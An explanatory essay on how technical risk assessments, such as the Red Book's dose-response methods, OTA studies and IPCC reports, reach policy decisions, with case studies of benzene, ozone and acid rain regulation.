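# How technical risk assessments enter policy-making, and whether contested framing limits their influence

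## What is a technical risk assessment, and how is one made?

Governments often ask scientists to estimate the danger of a technology, chemical or industrial practice before deciding what to do about it. In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for its 195 member governments, released one such estimate, a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Delegates from those governments, including the United States, had approved the report's summary line by line. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, the United States then asked for a note in the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings, and at the UN climate conference that December it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

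The report was a *risk assessment*, a structured estimate of what harm could occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Each government's later decision about its emissions was *risk management*, the choice of what to do about a risk, which also weighs costs, rights and values. *Framing* comes before both, and is the choice of what counts as the problem, which evidence bears on it and how to express the results. One framing is the question of what happens when the planet's average temperature rises by 1.5°C. Another is the question of which coastal towns need higher sea walls and who should pay for them, which calls for different evidence. Framing is *contested* when the parties dispute that choice and not only the facts within it. An assessment has *influence* to the extent that it changes what the government would otherwise have decided. A government's approval of a report is therefore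 weak evidence of influence, because the government may still do what it had already planned.

In the linear model, science first establishes the facts and policy then follows from them, so people who accept this model expect better science to bring better policy. Others think that more science can often settle little when the dispute is over framing. Judging between these views requires knowing how assessors work, especially where the data allow several answers and assessors must choose one.

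### The Red Book's four steps

Much of the vocabulary of risk assessment comes from US chemical regulation. Around 1980, after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, Congress ordered a study of how federal agencies assessed such risks. A committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, delivered the study, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, in March 1983. Regulators call it the Red Book, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes in a history of its own practice that it has followed the book's principles ever since.

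The committee divided risk assessment into hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. The figures in the book's first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, let readers follow one substance through these steps. The substance is a carcinogenic nitrosamine, one of a family of compounds that can form from nitrites in food.

In *hazard identification*, assessors determine whether exposure to the substance can cause the harm. Human data are rarely definitive, so assessors rely on experiments with rats and mice. They must decide whether one positive animal study is enough, how much a negative study should count against it, and whether benign tumours are evidence of cancer, since some probably turn malignant and others probably do not. The committee counted 25 points in this step alone at which an assessor must choose.

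*Dose-response assessment* estimates how the risk rises with the dose. Experimenters typically give one group of animals the highest dose it can tolerate, a second group half of that, and a control group none. People are usually exposed to far smaller doses, so assessors fit a curve to the results and extend it down to those doses. Experiments cannot check this extension. As of 1983, the largest study on record had used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, whereas regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

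The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. In the "one-hit" model, a single event in a cell can start a tumour. The probability of cancer at dose $d$ is $1 - e^{-qd}$, where $q$ measures the substance's potency. At low doses this is almost exactly $qd$, so halving the dose halves the risk. In the "multihit" model, a tumour needs several events, and risk can fall much faster than the dose. Reviewers applied both models, and a third called the multistage model, to data from one experiment on the nitrosamine to find the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The results were 0.03 parts per billion (one-hit), 0.04 (multistage) and 2.7 (multihit), so the highest was 90 times the lowest.

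In *exposure assessment*, assessors estimate who takes in the substance, how much and for how long. Direct measurements are usually incomplete, so assessors fill the gaps with assumptions about diet, habits and how chemicals move through air or water. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people take in the nitrosamine at 0.3 parts per billion and respond to it just as rats do.

*Risk characterisation* combines the earlier steps into a statement of the overall danger. On the one-hit model, 0.3 parts per billion is ten times the one-in-a-million dose, so the risk is 10 in a million and the assessor reports about 100 cancers. On the multihit model, the same concentration is a ninth of the one-in-a-million dose, and the assessor reports about one cancer at most. The assumption about rats also involves choosing how to convert animal doses to human ones, and the National Academies committee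 found that this choice can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

Biology narrows the options somewhat. The committee thought most experts would reject supralinear curves because nobody could conceive of a mechanism that would produce them. When biology can't settle the choice, an assessor may take the more cautious model, and the committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It also noted that the scientist who picks a model may see the choice as informed scientific judgement, while the official who receives the result sees it as a decision about how cautious regulation should be.

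Against this background, the committee gave its best-known advice in the closing chapter, *Recommendations*. It asked agencies to keep risk assessment and management *conceptually* distinct, because an assessment loses credibility once people suspect that the cost of a ban has affected the reading of the science. This advice is sometimes remembered as stricter than it was. The committee opposed moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies into a separate body, as an industry group and a bill in the House of Representatives had proposed. Assessors need to know which policy options are being considered so they can calculate the exposures each would produce, and officials need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain an estimate is. The committee's survey of agencies had also found no clear evidence that separating the staffs kept management concerns out of the science.

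The committee preferred procedural safeguards. It wanted an agency to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to separate the scientific basis for the assessment's conclusions from the policy basis. An independent panel would review the assessment but could not bind the agency. Uniform guidelines would fix in advance which model or conversion factor to use when the evidence does not favour one, so that assessors could not pick the model to suit the chemical. The committee did not expect these safeguards to end the arguments. It thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, and that even greatly improved assessments would leave people dissatisfied with the decisions.

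### The Office of Technology Assessment

A regulatory agency mostly assesses one substance at a time, under a statute that specifies what to look for, but legislators have to deal with whole technologies. In the 1960s, members of the US Congress complained that they relied on executive officials for advice while being expected to scrutinise those officials' programmes. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". That year Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives a detailed history of the office.

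The chair of any congressional committee could request an OTA study, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The OTA's governing board could also request one, as could its director after consulting the board. Much of the framing happened at this stage, before any analyst had started work, because a committee that asks how to speed up a technology will get a different study from one that asks whom the technology might hurt.

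The board had twelve voting members, six from each chamber, split equally between the two parties so that neither had control. The chair alternated between House and Senate with each new Congress. The board set the office's policies and appointed its director, who served as a nonvoting member, and it could consult an advisory council made up mainly of outside experts. The 1972 act covered physical, biological, economic, social and political effects, but the board's structure did not determine how much attention analysts should give each kind. Some critics later found the office inconsistent in how it selected ethical and social effects.

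Staff then did the research with much help from contractors, since Congress capped the staff at 143 for the office's last decade. They compared alternative programmes and estimated the effects of each, but by design they did not recommend any, which kept the office out of the final choice. The reports still involved judgement, because someone had to decide which alternatives were serious enough to include, and legislators may never think of an option that a report leaves out. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time.

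The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress cut off its funding in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink the government. Critics had complained for years that its reports came too slowly for the legislative calendar and that some were biased. In 1995 they argued mainly that the office duplicated work available elsewhere, since Congress already had other research offices and could turn to the National Academies or to universities. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from a consortium of social science associations, records that the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have saved the office. The closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated all 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Congress never repealed the founding act, so the office still exists in law, without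 staff or budget. The House voted to give it $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The OTA served one legislature and kept its clients away from the text. The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, serves nearly every government in the world and involves them throughout the process. It has become a common template for new assessment bodies. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, notes that the founders of the UN's biodiversity panel drew on it, and that some researchers want something similar for digital technologies. The IPCC's procedure, as adopted in Batumi (IPCC, 2013), is roughly as follows.

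At the scoping stage, experts meet to draft an outline, and member governments then decide whether to have a report and what it should cover. According to the IPCC, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo to advise on whether to prepare a special report on extreme events and climate adaptation, which the panel commissioned in 2009. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, yet governments argue over it. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports that some have opposed terms as basic as "fossil fuel" at this stage. Because there are no findings yet, these disputes are largely about framing.

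**Choice of authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected scientists who lead each of the panel's three working groups select from the lists. They must aim for a range of scientific views, a geographical spread, a gender balance and a mixture of newcomers and veterans. The rules do not rank these aims, so the selectors must weigh them against one another. The work is unpaid. The sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*. Hughes adds that little research has been published on some of the most vulnerable regions, and a balanced author team cannot make up for missing studies.

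**Drafting and review.** IPCC authors assess existing research and do no new experiments. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally over eight weeks, and both governments and experts comment on the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, whose job includes ensuring that the text reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The rules require authors to identify differing views that have "significant scientific or technical support", but authors decide how much support is significant.

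Authors use calibrated language, meaning standard terms that show readers how sure they are of each finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and rises with the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities. "Extremely likely", for example, means 95 to 100 per cent (Future Earth, *Medium confusion*). Some of the probabilities come from statistics or models, but the IPCC's *Technical Summary* for the fifth assessment states that both scales rest on the author teams' evaluations of the underlying science. Two competent teams could therefore read the same papers and choose different confidence levels, such as "medium" and "high".

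Assessors must also decide what to do with results that are alarming but uncertain. Before the 2007 report, some new model results showed much faster sea-level rise than earlier assessments had. Its authors could not agree on how far to trust the new method, so they left those results out of the headline statements. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, ask whether this served policymakers well, since coastal city planners may care a good deal about an unlikely but very bad outcome.

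**Government approval.** Governments *accept* the full chapters as a whole, without discussing each sentence. They *approve* the summary for policymakers, a short official digest, line by line, usually over a week, with the authors on the podium to answer objections. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they discuss it with the authors at the back of the room. A larger group of objectors gets a formal side meeting. If that fails too, the governments can note the disagreement or agree to delete the passage.

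The authors have real power over the text because a change made against their will would expose the organisation to severe criticism. De Pryck recounts the experience of the philosopher John Broome, an author on the fifth assessment. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day. De Pryck says most interventions make the text clearer. Disputes are harder to resolve when a finding affects a government's position in the climate negotiations. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income because they disliked its bearing on the coming Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors said afterwards that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers.

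Approving the summary can also lead to changes in the science chapters. After governments accept a chapter, IPCC rules allow only minor editorial corrections and changes needed to make it consistent with the approved summary.

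## By what routes does an assessment reach a government decision?

Some assessments have legal force because a statute or a court forbids an agency to regulate without one. Others, such as IPCC reports, do not oblige any government to act. More often, assessments reach government decisions informally, through experts who work in government, ideas that officials absorb over years, or because an assessment is ready when a crisis comes.

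### Legal duty

Heavy exposure to benzene, an industrial solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates hazards at work, limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm, and the oil industry challenged the cut in court. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, explained how the agency had arrived at the new limit.

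OSHA had not estimated the risk from benzene at 10 ppm. Its policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. When it proposed the benzene rule, it therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

The evidence on low exposures was thin. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, but its researchers pointed out that all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. An industry witness drew a dose-response curve and calculated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective level because nobody could quantify the benefit precisely. OSHA estimated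 that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs to lower the exposure of 35,000 people.

In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Stevens held in the lead opinion that before setting a new limit, OSHA had to show that existing exposures more likely than not posed a "significant risk", and that the limit would reduce it. In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Between those figures, the agency could decide what counted as significant. It could also lean towards caution in reading the data, so long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

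OSHA had asked whether anyone could prove a safe level of benzene, while Stevens wanted OSHA to prove a danger at 10 ppm. Neither could be proved in 1978, so the outcome depended on who had to supply the proof. Stevens stressed that the Court had made no factual findings of its own and had rejected none of OSHA's.

The agency then estimated the risk, and by that time better data were available. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) reconstructed workers' cumulative exposure from old air samples, interpolating where samples were missing. It measured exposure in ppm-years, so forty years at the old limit comes to 400 ppm-years. Workers with less than 40 ppm-years had died of leukaemia at about the normal rate (1.09 times), while those with 400 or more had died of it at 66 times the normal rate. In September 1987, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) cut the limit to 1 ppm for the second time, and this rule stood.

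The assessment made the rule lawful, but OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm because it thought industry could not feasibly go lower, which had also been its reason in 1978. *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), an article in The Synergist, a trade magazine for workplace health specialists, reports that OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, ten times the risk in Stevens's example of a significant risk.

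Later rules had to pass the same test. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower limits on dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts had agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended monitoring the workers' health. For butadiene, a chemical used in synthetic rubber, the evidence of significant risk was strong enough, and OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) cut the limit from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm. The benzene case had left open whether OSHA must also show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, but the Supreme Court's 1981 cotton dust ruling upheld a standard without requiring such a comparison.

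When the law requires an assessment, someone will read it, because a judge may ask for it. The requirement also slows rulemaking and makes protective rules harder to issue when data are scarce. OSHA issued its two benzene rules more than nine years apart, and both set the same limit.

### Experts inside government

A law can require an agency to commission an assessment, but the agency's staff still have to understand the result and argue for it. The political scientist Peter Haas studied networks of experts who do this, and in 1992 called them *epistemic communities*. *Expert knowledge and policymaking* (Christensen, 2020) reviews this work. Members of such a community may come from several disciplines, but they share values, a policy goal, and views on what causes what and how to test a claim. They have the most influence when some of them hold key posts in the bureaucracy, where they can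 define the problem for ministers before anyone has drafted options.

Shared values are part of what unites these experts, so a minister who hears from only one such network gets its framing along with its facts, and may not distinguish the two.

Specialists' access to government depends partly on recruitment. Christensen suggests that they can more easily enter a civil service that hires for particular positions than one that selects generalists by a central examination. Once inside, they face other demands, and the organisation can reshape or suppress the beliefs they brought with them. They can also lose their standing quickly if an economic crisis discredits the theories behind existing policy or a new government has different ideas about whose expertise is relevant.

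Haas's concept of an epistemic community is hard to apply because it requires detailed evidence of what a group's members believe. This evidence is rarely available, and Christensen notes that scholars have often used the label without it. Professions are easier to identify because their members share a type of degree, but an alliance of chemists, doctors and lawyers behind one policy would not count as a profession.

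### Gradual changes in how officials see a problem

Research also gets into government without anyone setting out to use it. Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist, argued in 1977 that officials turn to research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to problems. In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway says she thinks people in education still overlook this point. Scholars who followed Weiss distinguish three kinds of use. *Climbing the Ladder* defines *instrumental* use as a study leading officials to a particular decision they would not have made otherwise. In *conceptual* use, research changes how officials understand a problem without settling any one decision. In *symbolic* use, officials cite research to justify a position they already hold or to make a plan look scientific.

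Weiss's best-known evidence, reported in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), comes from interviews with 155 senior people in US federal, state and local mental health agencies. Asked whether they consciously used social science research to reach decisions, 7% gave a specific example and 50% described only general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Another 10% said yes but could not say how, 22% said they did not use research consciously, and 11%, including one who called it "garbage", said they never used it.

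A federal official gave the clearest example of instrumental use. The official's institute shifted its emphasis toward outpatient care after data showed that most alcoholics could do well with it. Evaluations had also found that patients relapsed without follow-up care, and providing it then became a condition for accrediting hospitals. Such examples were rare, even though Weiss says the interviewers pressed for them almost to the point of nagging.

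Weiss thought this was partly because of how large organisations work. Policy often builds up from small steps taken by staff in many offices, and no group meets to compare options and choose one. Someone may later ratify the result. The staff don't consult a report when they take these steps, but they act on what they know, and some of that comes from research they read years before.

Weiss called this process "knowledge creep", and nobody controls which parts of an assessment officials absorb. An official may remember that a chemical is dangerous but forget that the estimate rested on one choice of curve. The interviews show only what people said about their own thinking, and few people can trace where their ideas came from. The three categories are also hard to separate in practice. Christensen points out that a minister may appoint an expert purely for show, and the expert may still gain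 real influence.

### Timing

Some issues suddenly become urgent after experts have discussed them for years, which the slow absorption of expert ideas cannot explain. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. When the streams meet, a "window" for big changes opens, usually briefly, and advocates who have been waiting with a proposal try to push it through.

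An assessment can enter the problem stream by showing that a harm is real or larger than people thought, or the policy stream by comparing remedies. Whether it gets further depends on politics that the assessors do not control.

A *focusing event*, a sudden, visible incident that pushes an issue onto the political agenda, can open a policy window. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives an example from climate forecasting. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, disrupts weather across much of the world. Extreme weather in 1982–83 and 1992–93 drew attention to its economic costs, and scientists made a major effort to learn to predict it. In 1994 US agencies and universities set up a centre to turn the forecasts into advice for Pacific islands.

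A policy window can also open before an assessment is ready. By the late 1990s, managers of several water districts in Texas were ready to restrict pumping from the High Plains Aquifer, which farmers were draining. But they had no model they could use to convince farmers that limits were worthwhile, or to work out which limits would be effective. They only then began building ties with the universities and state agencies that could help. The opposite failure, which the OTA's critics complained of, is probably more common.

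Focusing events also draw more attention to some hazards than to others. An explosion at a chemical plant makes the news the same day. Leukaemia from benzene appears years after exposure, one patient at a time, and looks like any other leukaemia, so it takes a statistical study to detect the problem.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Some assessments fail even when they are on time and have a legal mandate. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that scientific information is more likely to lead to action if its intended users find it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice they face, credible if they think it is scientifically sound, and legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and took account of their values and circumstances. Because these are perceptions,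 the same report can have all three qualities for a state government and none for a farmer.

According to the 2002 working paper, the team reached this view by reviewing earlier research, holding workshops with scientists and officials on several continents, and comparing cases in four areas: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies.

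They concluded that an assessment must reach some minimum on each attribute, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment contained plenty of science, but it addressed questions that held little interest for the governments in the UN biodiversity convention, which largely ignored it. The early IPCC's weak point was legitimacy, because participants from developing countries objected that few of their scientists were involved.

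Making an assessment more relevant, credible or fair can weaken it in another of these respects. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility, but the scientists may spend years on a question no official needs answered. Inviting more groups makes the process fairer, but can broaden the subject until the assessment no longer addresses a decision anyone has to make. Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which gives them a stake in it but can make it less credible to others.

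The attributes can also support each other. The Pacific centre asked local water managers and farmers what they needed to know and used their rainfall and streamflow records in its forecasts. The forecasts became more relevant and more believable to local people because they concerned a river or a side of an island that everyone knew.

The centre is a *boundary organisation*, a term associated with David Guston, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2003 article. Such an organisation sits between scientists and decision-makers and answers to both. Its staff translate technical language, settle disputes about who does what, and help the two sides make "boundary objects", which both can use. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs* treats a risk assessment as one of these objects.

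In southwest Nebraska, two intermediaries connected the scientists modeling the aquifer with farmers and officials. One managed the local water district and answered to its voters and to state agencies. The other was a county extension agent, who brought university research to farmers and answered to the university and a county committee. Farmers and officials supplied the questions, such as what would happen if everyone switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model and had other scientists review it. Neither side could take over the process, because both intermediaries would have had to explain themselves to the other side.

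A boundary organisation can be accountable to several parties and still be closed, as the OTA was. It can also struggle if it is an outsider to the region it serves. An institute in New York tried to do for southern Africa roughly what the Pacific centre did for the islands, but had difficulty because it was foreign and needed local partners to give its forecasts standing.

The contrasts between Nebraska and Texas, and between the Pacific and southern Africa, suggest that intermediaries help, but the places differ in other ways too, and the team picked its cases. A bigger problem with the theory is that Cash and colleagues say that minimum levels of the three attributes exist but not where they are. When an assessment fails, one can nearly always find someone who thought it irrelevant, unsound or unfair, and say afterwards that it fell below the threshold. Christensen objects to a similar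 habit among scholars who explain an idea's success by its "fit" with the times but have no way of judging the fit apart from the success. The three attributes are a useful checklist for designing an assessment, but using them to explain why one worked requires evidence of what its users thought *before* the decision.

### How could anyone show influence?

SAPEA's *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019), a review by a consortium of European academies, concluded that no objective test can tell whether scientific advice has succeeded, because people judge the same result differently. Whether an assessment changed a policy is a narrower question. Answering it requires knowing what the government would have done without the assessment, but not deciding whether the policy was good.

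The easiest method is to count citations in laws, speeches and official documents. This captures symbolic use as readily as instrumental use and misses most conceptual use, since officials seldom record where their ideas came from. OSHA's explanation of its 1978 benzene rule filled 184 printed pages, many of them about studies of exposures well above 10 ppm. OSHA derived the limit from its general policy on carcinogens and its view of what industry could afford, but a citation count would suggest that those studies had determined it.

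Researchers can instead ask officials how much an assessment mattered. Surveys cover many agencies cheaply, but officials like to appear well informed, and usually only a few were close enough to a given decision to know. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* measured officials' views because so many things affect a real decision that it is hard to isolate the effect of one piece of evidence.

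*Process tracing* follows a single decision from start to finish. In Christensen's version, the researcher establishes what the experts first wanted, whether they had access to decision-makers, how they pressed their case, how the decision-makers responded, and how closely the final policy matched the experts' original position. Christensen used interviews and documents to study economists' influence on tax reform in several countries. Process tracing can expose a false claim of influence, for instance when the researcher finds that a minister had settled on the policy before the report arrived. It takes so much work that a researcher can study only a few cases, and it relies on participants' memories and whatever they wrote down.

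To cover more cases, a researcher could score how closely later policy matched the recommendations of hundreds of advisory reports. A match wouldn't prove that a report influenced policy, since the experts may have recommended what the minister or a powerful lobby already wanted.

None of these methods establishes what would have happened without the assessment. A *counterfactual* comparison addresses that directly, and is easiest when the alternative is well defined. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* examined the deaths attributable to the nine-year wait for the benzene limit. The alternative was clear because OSHA had already issued the 1 ppm rule once. The paper estimated that about 9,600 people had worked with benzene at between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 above that, and combined these figures with dose-response data from three studies. The result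 was still imprecise, because the studies implied risks at 10 ppm that differed more than threefold. The calculation also measures only how the delay affected workers, not how any assessment affected OSHA.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without a body like the IPCC. Researchers can run experiments on what individual officials read, but they cannot rerun the climate negotiations without the panel. In 1998 the researcher Shardul Agrawala argued that neither the UN climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission cuts, would have been possible without the IPCC. A chapter by Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist in *Part V* of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the panel (2022) sets out the objections. The first IPCC report did precede the convention, and the fifth preceded the Paris Agreement, but many other things were pushing governments in the same direction.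 Agrawala also pointed to the lobby groups that fossil fuel companies paid to find faults in the reports. This is decent evidence that the companies expected the reports to matter, but weaker evidence that the reports did matter.

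## Would better science be enough to settle policy?

The fossil fuel companies that paid lobby groups to attack the IPCC's reports seem to have expected governments to cut emissions once they accepted the science. The linear model rests on the same expectation. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Scientists can establish the facts about a risk without taking sides on what to do about it.
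2. If they establish those facts well enough, the people in dispute will accept them.
3. People who accept the same facts will more or less agree on what to do.

It follows that better science will settle policy.

Few scholars would accept all of this without qualification, but some defend versions of it. Haas, for instance, thinks scientists should reach a consensus among themselves before they have any contact with policymakers, as Sundqvist, Gasper and colleagues (2018) explain in *One world or two?*

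The model has considerable merit. Many policy disputes are partly about facts, and an assessment that both sides accept narrows the dispute to their other disagreements. Published evidence also limits what interest groups can credibly claim. A manufacturer can always argue that a ban would cost too much, but to call its product harmless, it has to explain away any measurements that suggest harm, and outsiders can check the explanation.

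Better science can also expose manufactured doubt. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the best-known case. In December 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met and hired a public relations firm. For decades they funded research into other causes of disease and told the public that the question was still open. "Doubt is our product," an executive at one company wrote in 1969. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who helped another company distribute its research money, later joined a few other physicists in disputing the evidence for global warming. In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reviewed the whole literature on smoking and concluded that it causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the following year.

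Even here, the facts did not settle the policy. The required warning was only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the same law temporarily stopped regulators from requiring a warning in advertisements. The companies' strategy also worked only because officials thought they had to wait for certainty. If everyone believes that facts decide policy, anyone who dislikes a policy has a reason to attack the facts. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz has taken this argument further than most.

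### Ozone

People often cite the ozone layer as an example of science driving policy. The layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up intact to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Other scientists had suggested a year earlier that chlorine could destroy ozone there in a chain reaction, but nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

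The US government acted on the hypothesis anyway, in steps that Pielke and Betsill (1997) trace in *Policy for science for policy*. Congress held its first hearing that December, and in 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans, for which manufacturers had substitutes. In October 1980 the EPA acknowledged that the remaining uses were dangerous too and called for a freeze on production.

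Then Ronald Reagan won the presidency, and the new head of the EPA had little interest in further rules. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought. The matter might have ended there if policy simply followed the science, but attempts to repeal the 1977 clause failed, and in November 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA for not obeying it. Early in 1985 yet another EPA head agreed to negotiate. British scientists reported the Antarctic "ozone hole", a springtime loss of about 40%, only after that, in May 1985.

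In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve CFCs. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief US negotiator, Benedick (2005), listed the evidence that was still missing. Thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a fall, not a rise. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the models. In December 1987, when the EPA proposed rules to carry out the treaty, it still assumed that CFCs had not caused the hole.

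Stronger evidence came soon after the Montreal Protocol was signed. About two weeks later, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia between 1969 and 1986, and blamed CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said that month that it would stop making them.

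So the findings that most people would now cite as the reason for the treaty came after it. Science still mattered before 1987, because without Molina and Rowland nobody would have suspected CFCs. Around 150 scientists of various nationalities had also produced a shared assessment of the stratosphere, and Benedick thinks governments, which started far apart, could not have agreed without a common body of data. His team once came across an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French CFC producer. But he also says that scientists had to work closely with the diplomats, which is hard to reconcile with Haas's advice to keep the two groups apart until the scientists agree.

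The linear model fits the years after 1988 much better. Expert panels reported regularly, and governments responded by speeding up the phase-out and extending it from 8 chemicals to more than 90. By then governments had already agreed on saving the ozone layer and eliminating CFCs, and the questions left for scientists were mostly about which chemicals to phase out and how fast.

Cheap substitutes are another popular explanation for the treaty. Pielke has cited them as a new option that broke a stalemate. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), thinks this gets the order wrong. Chemists had known of plausible substitutes since the 1970s, but producers stopped working on them around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, and the important breakthroughs began in early 1988. If Parson is right, the substitutes were more a result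 of the treaty than a cause of it.

Pielke and Betsill give most of the credit to the 1977 clause, which set in advance the level of evidence that would oblige the EPA to act. They think that without it the Reagan administration could have kept citing uncertainty to stay out of the negotiations. This is plausible, but they cannot show it, and they acknowledge that having only a few large producers to deal with also helped.

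### Acid rain

The US government tried to do the science first on acid rain. Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall as rain hundreds of kilometres away. In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to study the problem for ten years. At its height it spent more than $60 million a year, according to *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, a retrospective by Janetos, who worked on the programme at the EPA.

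NAPAP was supposed to publish interim assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. Under a new director, Laurence Kulp, it disbanded the group responsible for them and moved the money into natural science. Its only interim assessment came out in 1987. The summary said acid rain appeared to have acidified "some" lakes, and the Canadian environment minister called the assessment "voodoo science".

The United States and Canada hardly disagreed about the measurements, but they defined an acidic lake differently. *Assessing Acid Rain in the United States*, a chapter of Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues' book *Discerning Experts* (2019), explains that NAPAP counted a lake as acidic at pH 5 or below, while Canadian government scientists drew the line at pH 6, which is a tenth as acidic. About 2% of lakes in eastern Canada were below pH 5, while 16% in Quebec and 23% in Ontario were below pH 6. Biologists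 had seen damage above pH 5.6, but NAPAP's scientists replied that not every biological change is damage. NAPAP also reported the affected area as a percentage of all lake area, which made the problem look small, whereas the Canadians reported the number of affected lakes, which made it look large.

Kulp resigned soon after the report came out. His successor, James Mahoney, had to build an assessment almost from scratch, using research that different agencies had designed separately. The outputs of one model often didn't match the inputs of the next, and many of the scientists cared more about their own technical volumes, which ran to over 6,000 pages, than about the assessment. The final assessment appeared in 1991, after Congress had passed the law in November 1990.

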